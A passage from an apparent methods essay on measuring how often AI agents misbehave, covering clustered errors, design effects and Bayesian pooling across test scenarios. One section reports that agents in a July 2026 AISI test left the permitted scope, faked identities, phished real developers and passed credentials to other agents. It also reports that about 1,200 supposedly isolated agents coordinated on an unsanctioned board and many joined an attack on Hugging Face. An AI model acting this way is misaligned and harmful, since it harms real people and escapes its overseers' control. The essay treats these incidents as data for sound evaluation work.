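The formula for the clustered standard error requires independent groups. Scenarios from the same template are not independent, so the evaluator should group episodes by template. This leaves fewer groups, which makes the standard error unreliable.

Suppose that she made her 20 scenarios from four templates, five from each, and got pattern B. If both bad scenarios came from the same template, the clustered standard error is 8.7 percentage points. If they came from different templates, it is 5.0, which is smaller than the 6.7 she got when she ignored the templates. With only four groups, her estimate of uncertainty depends heavily on whether the two bad scenarios happened to share a template. The estimate is also too small on average, because it uses deviations from the sample mean, which is calculated from the same few groups.

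Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much this matters on real results. GSM-Symbolic is a set of school mathematics problems in which each template yields many variants. Qiu had a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, answer 20 variants of each of 250 templates, 64 times per variant, and then drew small evaluations from the stored answers. Each evaluation had 100 problems, with the same mix of difficulty and 16 attempts per problem. The designs differed only in the number of templates, and each was drawn 1,000 times. In the results below, the naive interval treats all 100 problems as independent, while the template bootstrap resamples whole templates, with all their variants, from the evaluated set.

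| Design | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Coverage of naive 95% interval | Coverage of template bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 variant each | 2.65 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 templates, 2 variants each | 3.88 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 templates, 5 variants each | 6.62 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 templates, 10 variants each | 9.24 | 51% | 85% |

The naive interval was about 13.5 points wide in every design, so a reader could not tell from its width that the score had become more than three times as variable. In the most concentrated design, the interval excluded the true score about half the time, and two versions of a model could easily score ten points apart with no real difference between them.

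Qiu's preliminary estimate of ρ for these templates was 0.74, so about three quarters of the variance lay between templates. At that value, going from five variants of each template to ten lowers the standard deviation by only about 2%. New wordings of the same problem were nearly as redundant as the repeats in pattern B.

The textbook formula nevertheless underestimated the effect of concentration. For ten variants per template it gives √(1 + 9 × 0.74) = 2.77, but the standard deviation actually grew by a factor of 3.52 in the data Qiu had set aside for the test. The discrepancy came from the finite supply of templates. The comparison design, with 100 different templates, used up a large part of the available pool, including 40 of 85 templates at one level of difficulty. An average over nearly half of a pool can't stray far from the average of the whole. Survey statisticians allow for this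 by multiplying the variance between sources by 1 − t/T, where t is the number of sources drawn and T the number available. With this *finite-population correction*, the prediction rose to 3.49. (When t equals T the factor is zero, which is why differences between scenarios drop out for the office evaluator's fixed set of 20.)

Clustering is much weaker in SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 code repositories. Qiu used the public results of 129 submitted systems and found a ρ of about 0.04. Most of this came from some repositories having harder tasks, and the median fell to 0.012 after he adjusted for difficulty. But a small ρ still matters when groups are large. Drawing 20 tasks from each of two repositories, rather than 40 at random, raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points, which made the 40 tasks about as informative as 26 randomly chosen ones. Choosing repositories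 with equal probability also lowered the average score by 3 to 4 points, an error that a wider interval would not correct.

The bootstrap did far worse on these tasks than on the mathematics problems. When Qiu resampled whole repositories, nominal 95% intervals covered the true value 91% of the time with eight repositories, 82% with four, 53% with two and 0% with one. With one repository, every resample contains the same 40 tasks, so the interval has no width.

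Statisticians have developed corrections for small numbers of groups. One, called CR2, enlarges the deviations before squaring them to offset the downward bias. Analysts usually combine it with a t distribution, which gives a larger multiplier than 1.96. In the example with four templates, CR2 raises the two possible standard errors from 5.0 and 8.7 points to 5.8 and 10.0, and the multiplier becomes 3.18. The resulting margins are more accurate but too wide to be very useful, at ±18 or ±32 points depending on whether the two bad scenarios happened to share a template.

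Another correction, the *wild cluster bootstrap*, repeatedly selects groups at random and flips the sign of every deviation in them, to find out how extreme a result chance could produce. Four groups allow only 16 combinations of signs, in eight mirror-image pairs, so the usual form of the test can't give a p-value below one in eight. Qiu notes that both corrections help but still depend on the groups in the analysed sample. A sample from a single source contains no variation between sources, so no calculation on it can estimate that variation.

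### Borrowing ρ from earlier results

To correct the naive interval, Qiu estimates ρ from other data, either a preliminary trial (a *pilot*) or earlier results on the same benchmark, and multiplies the interval's width by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ̂). For the average success rate, this brought coverage on the concentrated designs to 93–98% for GSM-Symbolic and 94–95% for SWE-bench, even when all 40 tasks came from one repository. Hierarchical models, which estimate the variation between groups together with each group's rate, can use outside information in a similar way.

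A useful pilot needs a fair number of source questions. With only six, Qiu's predictions of the increase in spread had errors ranging from −38% to +20%, compared with −11% to +16% with 15. His pilot for GSM-Symbolic took 2,560 model calls, compared with 1,600 for a single 100-problem evaluation. A pilot that large only makes sense if the evaluator will use its estimate of ρ many times. On SWE-bench, where earlier results were already available, predictions of the spread for a typical new system were almost as accurate when based on three submissions as on ten.

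A ρ taken from another evaluation may not fit the system under test. Among the SWE-bench submissions, the middle 90% of values ran from 0.007 to 0.073. Values measured on mathematics problems and software repairs also provide little evidence about ρ for lying or breaking rules. Misbehaviour that depends on a particular trigger could cluster more strongly than results on either kind of task.

The correction also failed for *pass@16*, the probability that at least one of 16 attempts at a problem succeeds. The widened intervals covered the true value only 85% of the time with 20 templates and 76% with ten. Qiu suggests that the pilot may have been too small to estimate ρ for a score that isn't a simple average, or that the simple formula may leave out parts of the sampling plan that matter more for pass@16, but he couldn't separate the two explanations. The failure matters for safety evaluation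 because the probability that an agent misbehaves at least once in 16 episodes has the same form.

The 250 GSM-Symbolic templates derive from only 100 original questions. In his first analysis, Qiu divided the templates between the pilot and the test within each level of difficulty, so 28 to 37 original questions had templates in both. Dividing by original question instead barely changed the results for average success, but it lowered the coverage for pass@16 from 87% and 80% to the 85% and 76% reported above. When an evaluator writes several templates around one idea, the true source may be the idea rather than the individual template.

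The other check used MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems with no source labels. Qiu grouped the problems by subject and difficulty and drew whole groups. The design-effect formula again predicted the spread fairly well, giving a factor of 3.14 against a measured 2.87. But the extra spread disappeared when he held the mix of subjects and difficulties constant. The formula fits any grouping that explains variance, so a good fit doesn't prove that problems from a common source resemble one another.

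### Counting the July 2026 incident

A real case of misconduct raises all these problems. In July 2026, AISI was testing seven models on two simulated computer networks, where agents had to find a protected piece of data. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. Some agents went beyond the task and acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 episodes. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single episode. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine episodes.

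| Model | Episodes | Episodes with an unsanctioned action | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 19 |

The nineteen cases do not amount to a sample of nineteen. AISI writes that they "were not separate incidents" and traces most of them to one sustained line of activity. An agent that has settled on a plan may need many actions to carry it out, and the later ones are unsurprising after the first. The total also depends on how long the agent continues and how the analyst divides its activity into actions. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduces AISI's timeline of the most serious episode, which spans 34.5 hours.

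Dividing 19 by 122 gives 16%, but this is not a proportion, since a few episodes with many incidents could push it above 100%. Counting messages would not help either. According to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*, AISI reviewed more than 212,000 messages, or about 1,700 per episode, and these are not independent chances to misbehave. AISI repeated episodes, so the rate should be counted per episode. It was 10 of 122, or 8%, averaged over seven models that AISI had not tested equally often.

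For the same reason, the 17 actions by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol don't show that Mythos 5 is eight times as prone to this behaviour. The behaviour occurred in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 episodes (21%) and 1 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (3%). If all these episodes were independent and the two models had the same rate, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time, which is fair evidence of a difference. But if the episodes were similar enough to produce a design effect of only 2, that probability would rise to about 9%.

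The two models may also have faced different conditions. In some episodes, AISI had misconfigured the task prompt so that the agent wrongly believed it couldn't solve the task without leaving the permitted scope. If more of those episodes went to one model, part of the gap would come from the prompt, though some agents with correct instructions also left the permitted scope. In later simulated replications, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5 but that models from other developers showed similar results.

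A more serious problem is that some episodes affected others. One agent left public messages for other agents working on the same task, and instructions for reusing accounts and material it had created. Later agents found and used them. The Record describes agents in supposedly separate sessions sharing login credentials in this way.

The design effect does not cover such a case, because it assumes that episodes of one scenario resemble each other because they have the same underlying rate, and that nothing passes from one episode to the next. When an agent reuses what an earlier one left behind, the observed rate depends on the order of the episodes and on how many came before. As an extreme case, suppose that eight of the nine Mythos 5 episodes went wrong only because of what the first had left online. The data would then contain a single spontaneous start. Even with all 43 episodes as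 the denominator, the Wilson interval for the rate of such starts would be 0.4% to 12%. Evaluators normally keep episodes apart by resetting the test environment after each one, but AISI could not reset the public internet.

The same problem arose on a much larger scale in an evaluation at OpenAI. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI agents, found that roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had been independent, the share that joined would be 58%, with a narrow Wilson interval of 55.5% to 61.1%. But they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. In a group of 1,200, even a ρ of 0.1 would give a design effect of about 121 and an effective sample size of ten. Since all the agents used one board, it may be more accurate to count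 them as a single observation.

AISI's reviewers found unsanctioned actions in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 episodes, which gives a Wilson interval of 11% to 35%. The interval is valid if the episodes were independent, all had the same probability of an unsanctioned action, and the reviewers missed none. The leftovers cast doubt on independence, and the misconfigured prompts cast doubt on equal probability. The probability may also have been lower in the episodes that AISI stopped when it discovered the problem on 28 July, because the agent had less time to misbehave.

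Even if all the assumptions held, the interval would describe only those two challenges, with open internet access and no filters. AISI's evidence about cyber challenges in general also comes from just these two. If the 43 episodes were split evenly between them and ρ were 0.1, the effective sample size would be 14 and the interval would run from 7% to 47%. That value of ρ is a guess, because two challenges are too few to estimate it.

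The evaluation also came to public attention because something went wrong in it, so the behaviour is probably more frequent there than in evaluations generally. The Record reports that AISI has begun to scan about 40,000 earlier episodes for similar behaviour. Those episodes were not picked for their outcome, so they would give a better idea of how often agents do this across AISI's tests.

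## Can a few episodes per scenario show how behaviour differs between scenarios?

The intraclass correlation reduces the differences between scenarios to one number. Someone deciding whether to deploy the office agent would want more detail, such as how many scenarios have any chance of producing a false claim, and whether the agent lies every time in some of them. The answers depend on the *spread of rates*, which is the distribution of the rates pᵢ over the population of scenarios. With few episodes per scenario, the evaluator can't determine the whole spread, however many scenarios they run.

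### What m episodes can show

One episode per scenario shows only how often an agent lies on average. Even with a million scenarios, an agent that lies 10% of the time in every scenario would look the same as one that always lies in a tenth of the scenarios and never in the rest.

Two episodes per scenario give a little more. In a scenario with rate p, both episodes contain a false claim with probability p², exactly one does with probability 2p(1 − p), and neither does with probability (1 − p)². Write μ₁ for the average of p over the population and μ₂ for the average of p². These averages are the first and second *moments* of the spread. Averaging the three probabilities over all scenarios gives the expected shares:

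two false claims: μ₂

one false claim: 2μ₁ − 2μ₂

no false claims: 1 − 2μ₁ + μ₂

These formulas depend only on the moments μ₁ and μ₂, so two populations with the same μ₁ and μ₂ produce the same results, apart from chance, however else they differ. The following example shows two such populations.

| | Scenarios and their rates | μ₁ | μ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | 20% at 0.5, 80% at 0 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 |
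| Population 2 | 2% at 1, 21.3% at 0.375, 76.7% at 0 | 0.02 + 0.08 = 0.10 | 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.05 |

In either population, the agent will lie in both episodes in 5% of scenarios, in one episode in 10% and in neither in 85%. But in population 1 the agent lies at most half the time in any scenario, while in population 2 there are 2% of scenarios where it always lies. If the evaluator ran ten episodes per scenario, the agent would lie in all ten in about 0.02% of scenarios in population 1 and in 2% in population 2. A prediction of that share from two episodes per scenario could therefore be wrong by a factor of 100.

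The same argument works for any number of episodes, m. The probability of x false claims in m episodes is a constant times pˣ(1 − p)ᵐ⁻ˣ. Expanding this gives powers of p no higher than pᵐ, so its average over the population depends only on the first m moments of p. In *Learning Populations of Parameters*, Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017) use this fact to prove that no method can recover the whole spread from a fixed number of trials per unit.

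### Bounds and assumptions

Known moments still rule out many populations. *Estimating the Wasserstein barycenter of one-dimensional distributions under sparse sampling* (2026) notes that they bound the spread even where they do not determine it. In the example, the agent always lies in at most 4.7% of scenarios. At that maximum, it lies at a rate of 5.6% in each of the other 95.3%, which again gives an average of 0.10 and a second moment of 0.05.

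The share of scenarios with any risk must be at least μ₁²/μ₂, or 20%, but it could be as high as 100%. Population 1 has risk in 20% of its scenarios, while the population just described has some risk in every one. An evaluator with two episodes per scenario could not tell these populations apart.

In two extreme cases, the first two moments determine the whole distribution of rates. If μ₂ equals μ₁², the variance of the rates is zero, so every scenario has the same rate. If μ₂ equals μ₁, the average of p(1 − p) is zero, so every rate is either 0 or 1. Telling these two cases apart is impossible with one episode per scenario but easy with two.

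Assumptions can also narrow the possibilities. Suppose the evaluator believes that there are only two types of scenario, each with its own rate. She must then estimate the two rates and the share of one type. Two episodes per scenario give only two independent equations for these three unknowns, as *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) points out for this case. Population 1 and the population with 4.7% of scenarios at a rate of 1 both have two types, and they produce the same data. *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* (2015) cites a 1964 result that K types require at least 2K − 1 episodes per scenario. Two types therefore need three episodes, and three types need five. However, the data can't confirm the number of types. With five episodes per scenario, a population with many types can still match the first five moments of one with three.

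### What a third episode adds

A third episode per scenario lets us estimate the third moment, the average of p³. It is 0.025 in population 1 and about 0.031 in population 2, so the expected results for the two populations now differ.

| False claims in three episodes | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.5% | 81.9% |
| 1 | 7.5% | 9.4% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 5.6% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 3.1% |

The differences are small. If the evaluator compares only the share of scenarios with three false claims, she needs about 5,200 scenarios, or 15,600 episodes, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a 5% risk of a false alarm. She would then expect about 130 such scenarios in population 1 and 163 in population 2. A test that uses all four rows of the table needs only about 700 scenarios, but it works only if she already knows that her scenarios come from one of these two populations, because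 a slightly different average rate would also change the middle rows. With the office agent's 20 scenarios, she would expect an average of about 0.5 scenarios with three false claims in either population.

### Recovering the spread from many scenarios

A histogram of the share of episodes with false claims in each scenario makes the scenarios look more different than they are. If every scenario has a false-claim rate of 10% and the evaluator runs each one three times, about 73% of scenarios will show no false claims, 24% will show one and nearly 3% will show two or three. A reader might think the last group is dangerous, though all the scenarios have the same rate. Adding more scenarios would make the histogram smoother but no less misleading.

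Tian and colleagues estimate the moments instead. If x of a scenario's m episodes contain a false claim, they divide the number of ways to pick k of those x episodes by the number of ways to pick k of all m. The average of this ratio over the scenarios is an unbiased estimate of the k-th moment. They then search for a distribution of rates whose moments are closest to the estimates.

In pattern B, two of the 20 scenarios gave a false claim all three times, so the ratio is 1 for those two and 0 for the other 18, for every k up to 3. All three moments are therefore estimated at 0.10, the extreme case where every rate is 0 or 1. In pattern A, six scenarios gave one false claim each, so the first moment is again estimated at 0.10, but the second and third are estimated at zero. No population has such moments, because μ₂ can't be smaller than μ₁², which is 0.01 here.

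The *maximum likelihood* method avoids impossible estimates by choosing, from all possible spreads, the one that makes the observed counts most probable. Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019) note in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* that observed counts often match no possible spread exactly, so the method picks the nearest possible one. For pattern A, it estimates a rate of 10% in every scenario. For pattern B, it estimates a rate of 100% in a tenth of scenarios and 0% in the rest.

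With only 20 scenarios, other populations remain plausible. In population 1, where the agent lies half the time in a fifth of scenarios, there is a 12% chance that none of the 20 scenarios would show more than one false claim. So even pattern A, the more uniform of the two, is weak evidence against there being a substantial minority of bad scenarios.

Both papers measure error by the *earth mover's distance*, which is the average distance the estimated rates would have to shift to match the true spread. The error rates for N scenarios with t episodes each are as follows, up to constant factors.

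| Method | Error | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Histogram of observed shares | 1/√t + 1/√N | any t and N |
| Matching moments | 1/t | t at most of the order of log N |
| Maximum likelihood | 1/t | t at most of the order of log N |
| Maximum likelihood | 1/√(t log N) | t above that, up to roughly N^(2/9) |

Using all scenarios together to remove the chance variation in each one reduces the error from 1/√t to 1/t. However, Tian and colleagues prove that for every method there is some population on which the expected error exceeds 1/(4t), however many scenarios are used. For three episodes per scenario, that bound is 0.083. Matching moments fails when t is large compared with log N, because the estimates of the higher moments become too noisy, but Vinayak and colleagues show that maximum likelihood keeps improving in that range.

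These results describe how errors shrink, but they guarantee little with three episodes per scenario. For matching moments, the explicit bound on the error is π/t, where t is the number of episodes per scenario, plus a term that shrinks as the number of scenarios, N, grows. At t = 3, π/t is about 1.05, which is already larger than the greatest possible distance between two spreads of rates. The second term contains the factor 3ᵗ/√N, so each extra episode per scenario requires at least nine times as many scenarios to keep that term from growing.

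In practice the methods can do much better than the guarantee. Tian and colleagues tested theirs on 25,156 airline flights, where each flight's rate was its chance of departing at least 15 minutes late. They had at least 50 records for each flight, so they knew the true spread of rates closely, and they recovered it well from six or ten records per flight. But few agent evaluations have 25,000 scenarios, and each flight had two to three times as many observations as each of the office agent's scenarios.

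### Repeated runs of research agents

For real agents, most published measurements give the intraclass correlation rather than the whole spread. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran web-search agents 64 times per question on two benchmarks. They used all 165 validation questions in GAIA, which tests reasoning and tool use at three levels of difficulty, and a random 50 of the 824 questions in FRAMES, which tests finding and combining facts from several documents.

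| Test | Model | Accuracy | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA level 1 | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.561 |
| GAIA level 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.774 |
| GAIA level 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.662 |
| GAIA level 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.745 |
| GAIA level 3 | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 |
| GAIA level 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 |
| FRAMES | eight configurations | 34.2 to 77.3% | 0.496 to 0.735 |

In most of these tests, more than half of the variance lay between questions. Mustahsan and colleagues read a high correlation as a sign that an agent behaves consistently, and conclude that GPT-5 is more consistent than GPT-4o at level 3. But the correlation is the share of the total variance that lies between questions, so it can be low even for a consistent agent if the questions are almost equally hard for it.

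A more direct check is to calculate from their figures the probability that two runs of the same question disagree. This is twice the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), or about 9% for GPT-4o and 19% for GPT-5. GPT-4o was more predictable at level 3 because it almost always failed. The correlation also depends on the mix of questions. For GPT-4o, it was 0.304 on the level 3 questions alone but 0.671 on a random sample of 50 questions from all three levels.

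Mustahsan and colleagues also examined how many trials it takes for the correlation to settle. They report 8 to 16 for the easier levels and about 32 for level 3. The values always settled downwards, which they explain as an early overestimate of the differences between questions. The cause seems to be their formula. It takes the variance of the questions' average scores as the variance between questions, but with T trials each average still contains chance variation, equal to the variance within questions divided by T. If the true correlation is ρ, the formula should therefore give about

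[ρ + (1 − ρ)/T] / [1 + (1 − ρ)/T].

Choosing ρ to match the value at 64 trials gives predictions for the smaller numbers of trials.

| Trials | GPT-4o, level 3: reported | GPT-4o: predicted | GPT-5, level 3: reported | GPT-5: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.428 | 0.480 | 0.686 | 0.686 |
| 4 | 0.382 | 0.402 | 0.658 | 0.659 |
| 8 | 0.341 | 0.353 | 0.636 | 0.643 |
| 16 | 0.322 | 0.326 | 0.631 | 0.635 |
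| 64 | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.629 | 0.629 |

The flaw in the formula accounts for nearly all of the decline. With three episodes per scenario, the same formula would give a correlation of 0.25 for an agent whose rate is identical in every scenario. The estimator based on M_between and M_within subtracts the chance variation, which removes this drift, so an evaluator can use it with two or three episodes per scenario. Its estimates are still noisy, and if there are few scenarios, running more episodes in each won't fix that.

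### Mixed results on coding tasks

In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) use 16 coding scenarios, each with a neutral and an ill-tempered simulated user, making 32 test points. They ran GLM-5.1, a mid-range model, five times on each point and used programs to check whether the work met the requirements. The model passed all five times on 15 points, failed all five times on one, and had mixed results on the other 16. But the benchmark's overall quality index varied little between the five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a scale of 100, so a stable average score does not show that an agent behaves the same way each time in the same scenario.

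The average pass rate was 72.5%. The observed pass rates have a variance of 0.097 across points, but the estimated variance of the underlying rates, by the method of moments, is only 0.071, so about a quarter of the observed variance is due to chance. The intraclass correlation is a little over a third.

Podivilov and colleagues conclude that the variation is concentrated in a small set of unstable points, but that set is half of the points. Some of the 15 points that passed all five times may be unstable too, since a point with a pass rate of 90% passes five times in a row 59% of the time. Two very different distributions of pass rates fit the counts about equally well. In the first, 49% of points always pass and the rest each pass 47% of the time. The second is a smooth beta distribution with parameters 1.3 and 0.5, in which no point always passes.

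| Passes in five runs | Observed points | Expected, two types | Expected, smooth spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 3 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 5.4 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.1 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 15 | 15.9 | 13.6 |

If the developers ran each point 20 times, the expected share of points passing every time would be 49% under the first spread and 23% under the second. The results from five runs per point aren't enough to tell which spread is right, mainly because there are so few points. The two spreads differ slightly in their first five moments, so five runs per point could distinguish them if there were enough points. The 32 points may also hold less information than 32 independent points would, since each scenario appears twice.

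### Voice agents and the fifth moment

*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents in simulated phone calls about flights, human resources and computer support. It ran 12 systems five times on each of 213 scenarios. For some of the systems, it divided the variance of each score among scenarios, trials and the language model that assigned some of the scores.

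| Source of variance | Scores from the model grader | Scores computed by fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated trials | 40.4 to 80.4% | 52.7 to 100% |
| Model grader | 5.5 to 37.5% | none |

Differences between scenarios accounted for 0 to 47.3% of the variation, depending on the score, and always for less than differences between trials did. This is nearly the reverse of what Mustahsan and colleagues found. One likely reason is that the scenarios within each domain resemble one another more than GAIA's questions do. Another is that the caller is a language model, so no two conversations about the same flight are identical. Bogavelli and colleagues attribute the variation between trials to the voice agents, but some of it may come from the caller, even though they checked the simulated calls and reran the faulty ones.

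Systems with similar average scores can differ in how their passes are spread across scenarios. On accuracy, a system built on Gemini-3-Flash with a separate speech model passed 43% of trials and GPT-Realtime-1.5 passed 47%. The Gemini system passed at least once in 81% of scenarios, compared with 71% for GPT-Realtime-1.5. But GPT-Realtime-1.5 scored higher on *pass^5*, the probability of passing all five trials of a scenario, with 28% compared with 16% for the Gemini system. GPT-Realtime-1.5 seems to have a clearer division between the scenarios it can and can't handle.

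Pass^5 is the probability that a scenario passes five runs out of five, averaged over scenarios (the fifth moment of the distribution of true pass rates). Bogavelli and colleagues estimate it by raising each scenario's observed pass rate to the fifth power and averaging the results. This overestimates pass^5 because observed pass rates are more spread out than true ones. For a scenario with a true pass rate of 50%, the probability of five passes is 3.1%, but this method gives 11% on average. On the AgentLens counts it would give 52%, while the unbiased estimate, the share of points that passed all five runs, is 47%. The true gap between passing at least once and passing every time is therefore probably wider than the median of 44 percentage points that Bogavelli and colleagues report for accuracy.

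The same method would also produce a figure for pass^10 from five trials per scenario, but that figure would depend on the tenth moment, which five trials can only bound.

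## How can scenarios with little data borrow from the others?

Three episodes are too few to tell whether the office agent lies about the payroll check 5% or 50% of the time, but the other 57 episodes help a little. If the agent almost never lies about invoices and customs forms, a single lie about payroll is more likely to be a rare slip than a habit. How much weight to give the other episodes depends on how much the scenarios differ, which the evaluator has to judge from the same limited data.

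### Separate, merged or partly pooled

One option is to treat every scenario separately, as *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) does for prompts by giving each an independent Beta prior. If the office evaluator did the same with uniform priors, she would estimate a rate of 80% for each of the two bad scenarios in pattern B and 20% for each of the 18 clean ones. Each estimate looks reasonable by itself, but their average is 26%, and the agent lied in only 10% of the episodes. The average is too high because a uniform prior pulls every estimate towards 50%, which raises the 18 clean scenarios and lowers only the two bad ones.

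The same thing happens with real data. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) ran two small language models 25 times on each prompt of a test for invented software packages. The plain average was 4% for both models, but giving each prompt its own uniform prior raised the estimate to 7%.

The opposite choice is to merge all the scenarios, which assumes they share one rate. Every scenario then gets an estimate of 10%, including the two where the agent lied every time.

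*Partial pooling* gives each scenario an estimate between its own observed share and the overall average. The more episodes a scenario has, the closer its estimate is to its own share. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) applies partial pooling to language-model evaluations and finds it particularly useful when some items have many more observations than others.

### The beta-binomial model

The simplest version assumes that each scenario's rate pᵢ is a random draw from a Beta distribution with mean μ and strength κ (the Greek letter kappa):

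pᵢ ~ Beta(μκ, (1 − μ)κ).

The number of false claims in m episodes, x, then follows a binomial distribution with rate pᵢ. When κ is large, the rates lie close to μ, and when it is small they spread out towards 0 and 1. The variance of this distribution is μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1). Dividing by μ(1 − μ), the variance of a single episode, gives the intraclass correlation:

ρ = 1/(κ + 1).

After x false claims in m episodes, the updated distribution for the scenario is Beta(μκ + x, (1 − μ)κ + m − x). Its mean is the partially pooled estimate:

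(x + κμ)/(m + κ).

The other scenarios therefore count as κ extra episodes, a share μ of which contained a lie. The scenario's own share has a weight of m/(m + κ). If κ is 9, that weight is 25% with three episodes and 57% with twelve.

The estimates below take μ as 10% and use three episodes per scenario.

| κ | ρ | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | close to 1 | 0% | 33% | 100% |
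| 1 | 0.5 | 2.5% | 27.5% | 77.5% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 5% | 22% | 55% |
| 9 | 0.1 | 7.5% | 16% | 32.5% |
| 49 | 0.02 | 9% | 11% | 15% |
| unlimited | 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

An agent that lied in all three episodes of a scenario gets an estimated lying rate of 55% if κ is 3 and 15% if κ is 49. If the developer holds back any agent with an estimated rate above 25% in some scenario, whether it releases this agent depends on κ. The credible interval runs from 18% to 89% with a κ of 3 and from 7% to 26% with a κ of 49. The second interval is narrower only because the analyst has assumed that the scenarios are nearly alike.

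### What the data reveal about κ

The evaluator can compare values of κ by how probable each makes her counts. In pattern A, with μ held at 10%, the counts are most probable when κ is unlimited, meaning that the scenarios don't differ. But the counts are still half as probable with a κ of 9, and about a seventh as probable with a κ of 3. This evidence is weak, so the estimate for a scenario with one lie in three could be anywhere from 10% to about 20%.

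Pattern B is more informative. The best fit is a κ close to zero, and a κ of 49 makes the counts about 150,000 times less probable, so the evaluator can rule out near-identical scenarios. But a κ of 0.1 fits almost as well as the best value, and even a κ of 1 is possible. The estimate for the two bad scenarios is 97% with a κ of 0.1 and 77.5% with a κ of 1.

Earlier evaluations that measured the correlation ρ can supply a value for κ, since κ = 1/ρ − 1. The correlations that Mustahsan and colleagues measured for web-search agents on GAIA correspond to a κ between 0.3 and 2.3. With κ in that range, the estimated lying rate for a scenario with three lies in three episodes would be between 61% and 92%. On some of the voice-agent scores from Bogavelli and colleagues, however, differences between scenarios contributed nothing to the variation, so ρ is zero and κ is infinite. Both studies measured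 skill, not misconduct.

### How much the prior matters

A fully Bayesian analysis gives μ and κ their own priors and averages over all plausible values. Bowyer and colleagues do this in a few lines of code. They draw many pairs of μ and κ from the priors, weight each pair by how probable it makes the observed counts, and calculate the interval from the weighted pairs.

This was the model that kept its stated coverage in their small clustered samples. The simulation favoured this model by drawing κ from the prior it assumed.

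Analysts commonly use a gamma distribution, which allows any positive value, as the prior for κ. Bowyer and colleagues use one with an average of 1. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from AISI, uses one with an average of 10 for a similar parameter. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes an assessor whose moderate confidence is worth 30 to 100 observations, and translates this into stronger gamma priors, with averages from 30 to 100. The estimates below show how these priors affect the results for the office agent, with μ again fixed at 10%.

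| Prior on κ (shape, rate) | Average κ | Pattern A, 1 of 3 | Pattern A, 0 of 3 | Pattern B, 3 of 3 | Pattern B, 0 of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma(1, 1) | 1 | 22.5% | 4.6% | 94% | 0.6% |
| Gamma(1, 0.1) | 10 | 15.0% | 7.9% | 92% | 0.9% |
| Gamma(3, 0.1) | 30 | 12.5% | 8.9% | 52% | 5% |
| Gamma(10, 0.1) | 100 | 10.7% | 9.7% | 13% | 10% |

In pattern A, the estimate for a scenario with one lie doubles from the strongest prior to the weakest. In pattern B, the two weaker priors give similar estimates because the data are strong enough to pull κ down. The data have less effect on κ under the two stronger priors. With the last prior, the estimate is only 13% even after six lies in six episodes, because that prior gives practically no chance to a κ below 3. A confidence equivalent to 30 to 100 observations may suit broad fields such as reasoning, each tested with hundreds of questions,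 but it far outweighs the data from three episodes.

An evaluator who pools should therefore publish such a table, with priors that differ mainly in κ, and say which conclusions hold under all of them. Trying several priors on μ isn't enough. In pattern B, the conclusion that two scenarios are much worse than the rest holds under three of the four priors, and she can defend rejecting the fourth because the counts are so improbable under the values of κ it gives most weight to.

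Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues build this kind of check into their method, HIP-LLM. They specify a range for each parameter of the priors, compute the results for many combinations and report the lowest and highest. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 on two coding and two reading benchmarks. Changing the priors on μ mostly moved the estimated reliability up or down, while changing those on κ mostly changed the width of the reported range.

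Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues' comparison with simpler methods provides little evidence about sparse data. In one simulation, with 100 to 1,000 observations for each of four task types, an analysis without pooling put overall reliability at 57.33% and HiBayES put it at 57.32%. With that many observations, pooling barely changes the estimate. Each field also contained only two task types, too few to estimate how much task types differ. They exclude agents whose tasks depend on one another through memory or tool use, but an office agent that starts each episode afresh could arguably still meet their assumption of independent tasks.

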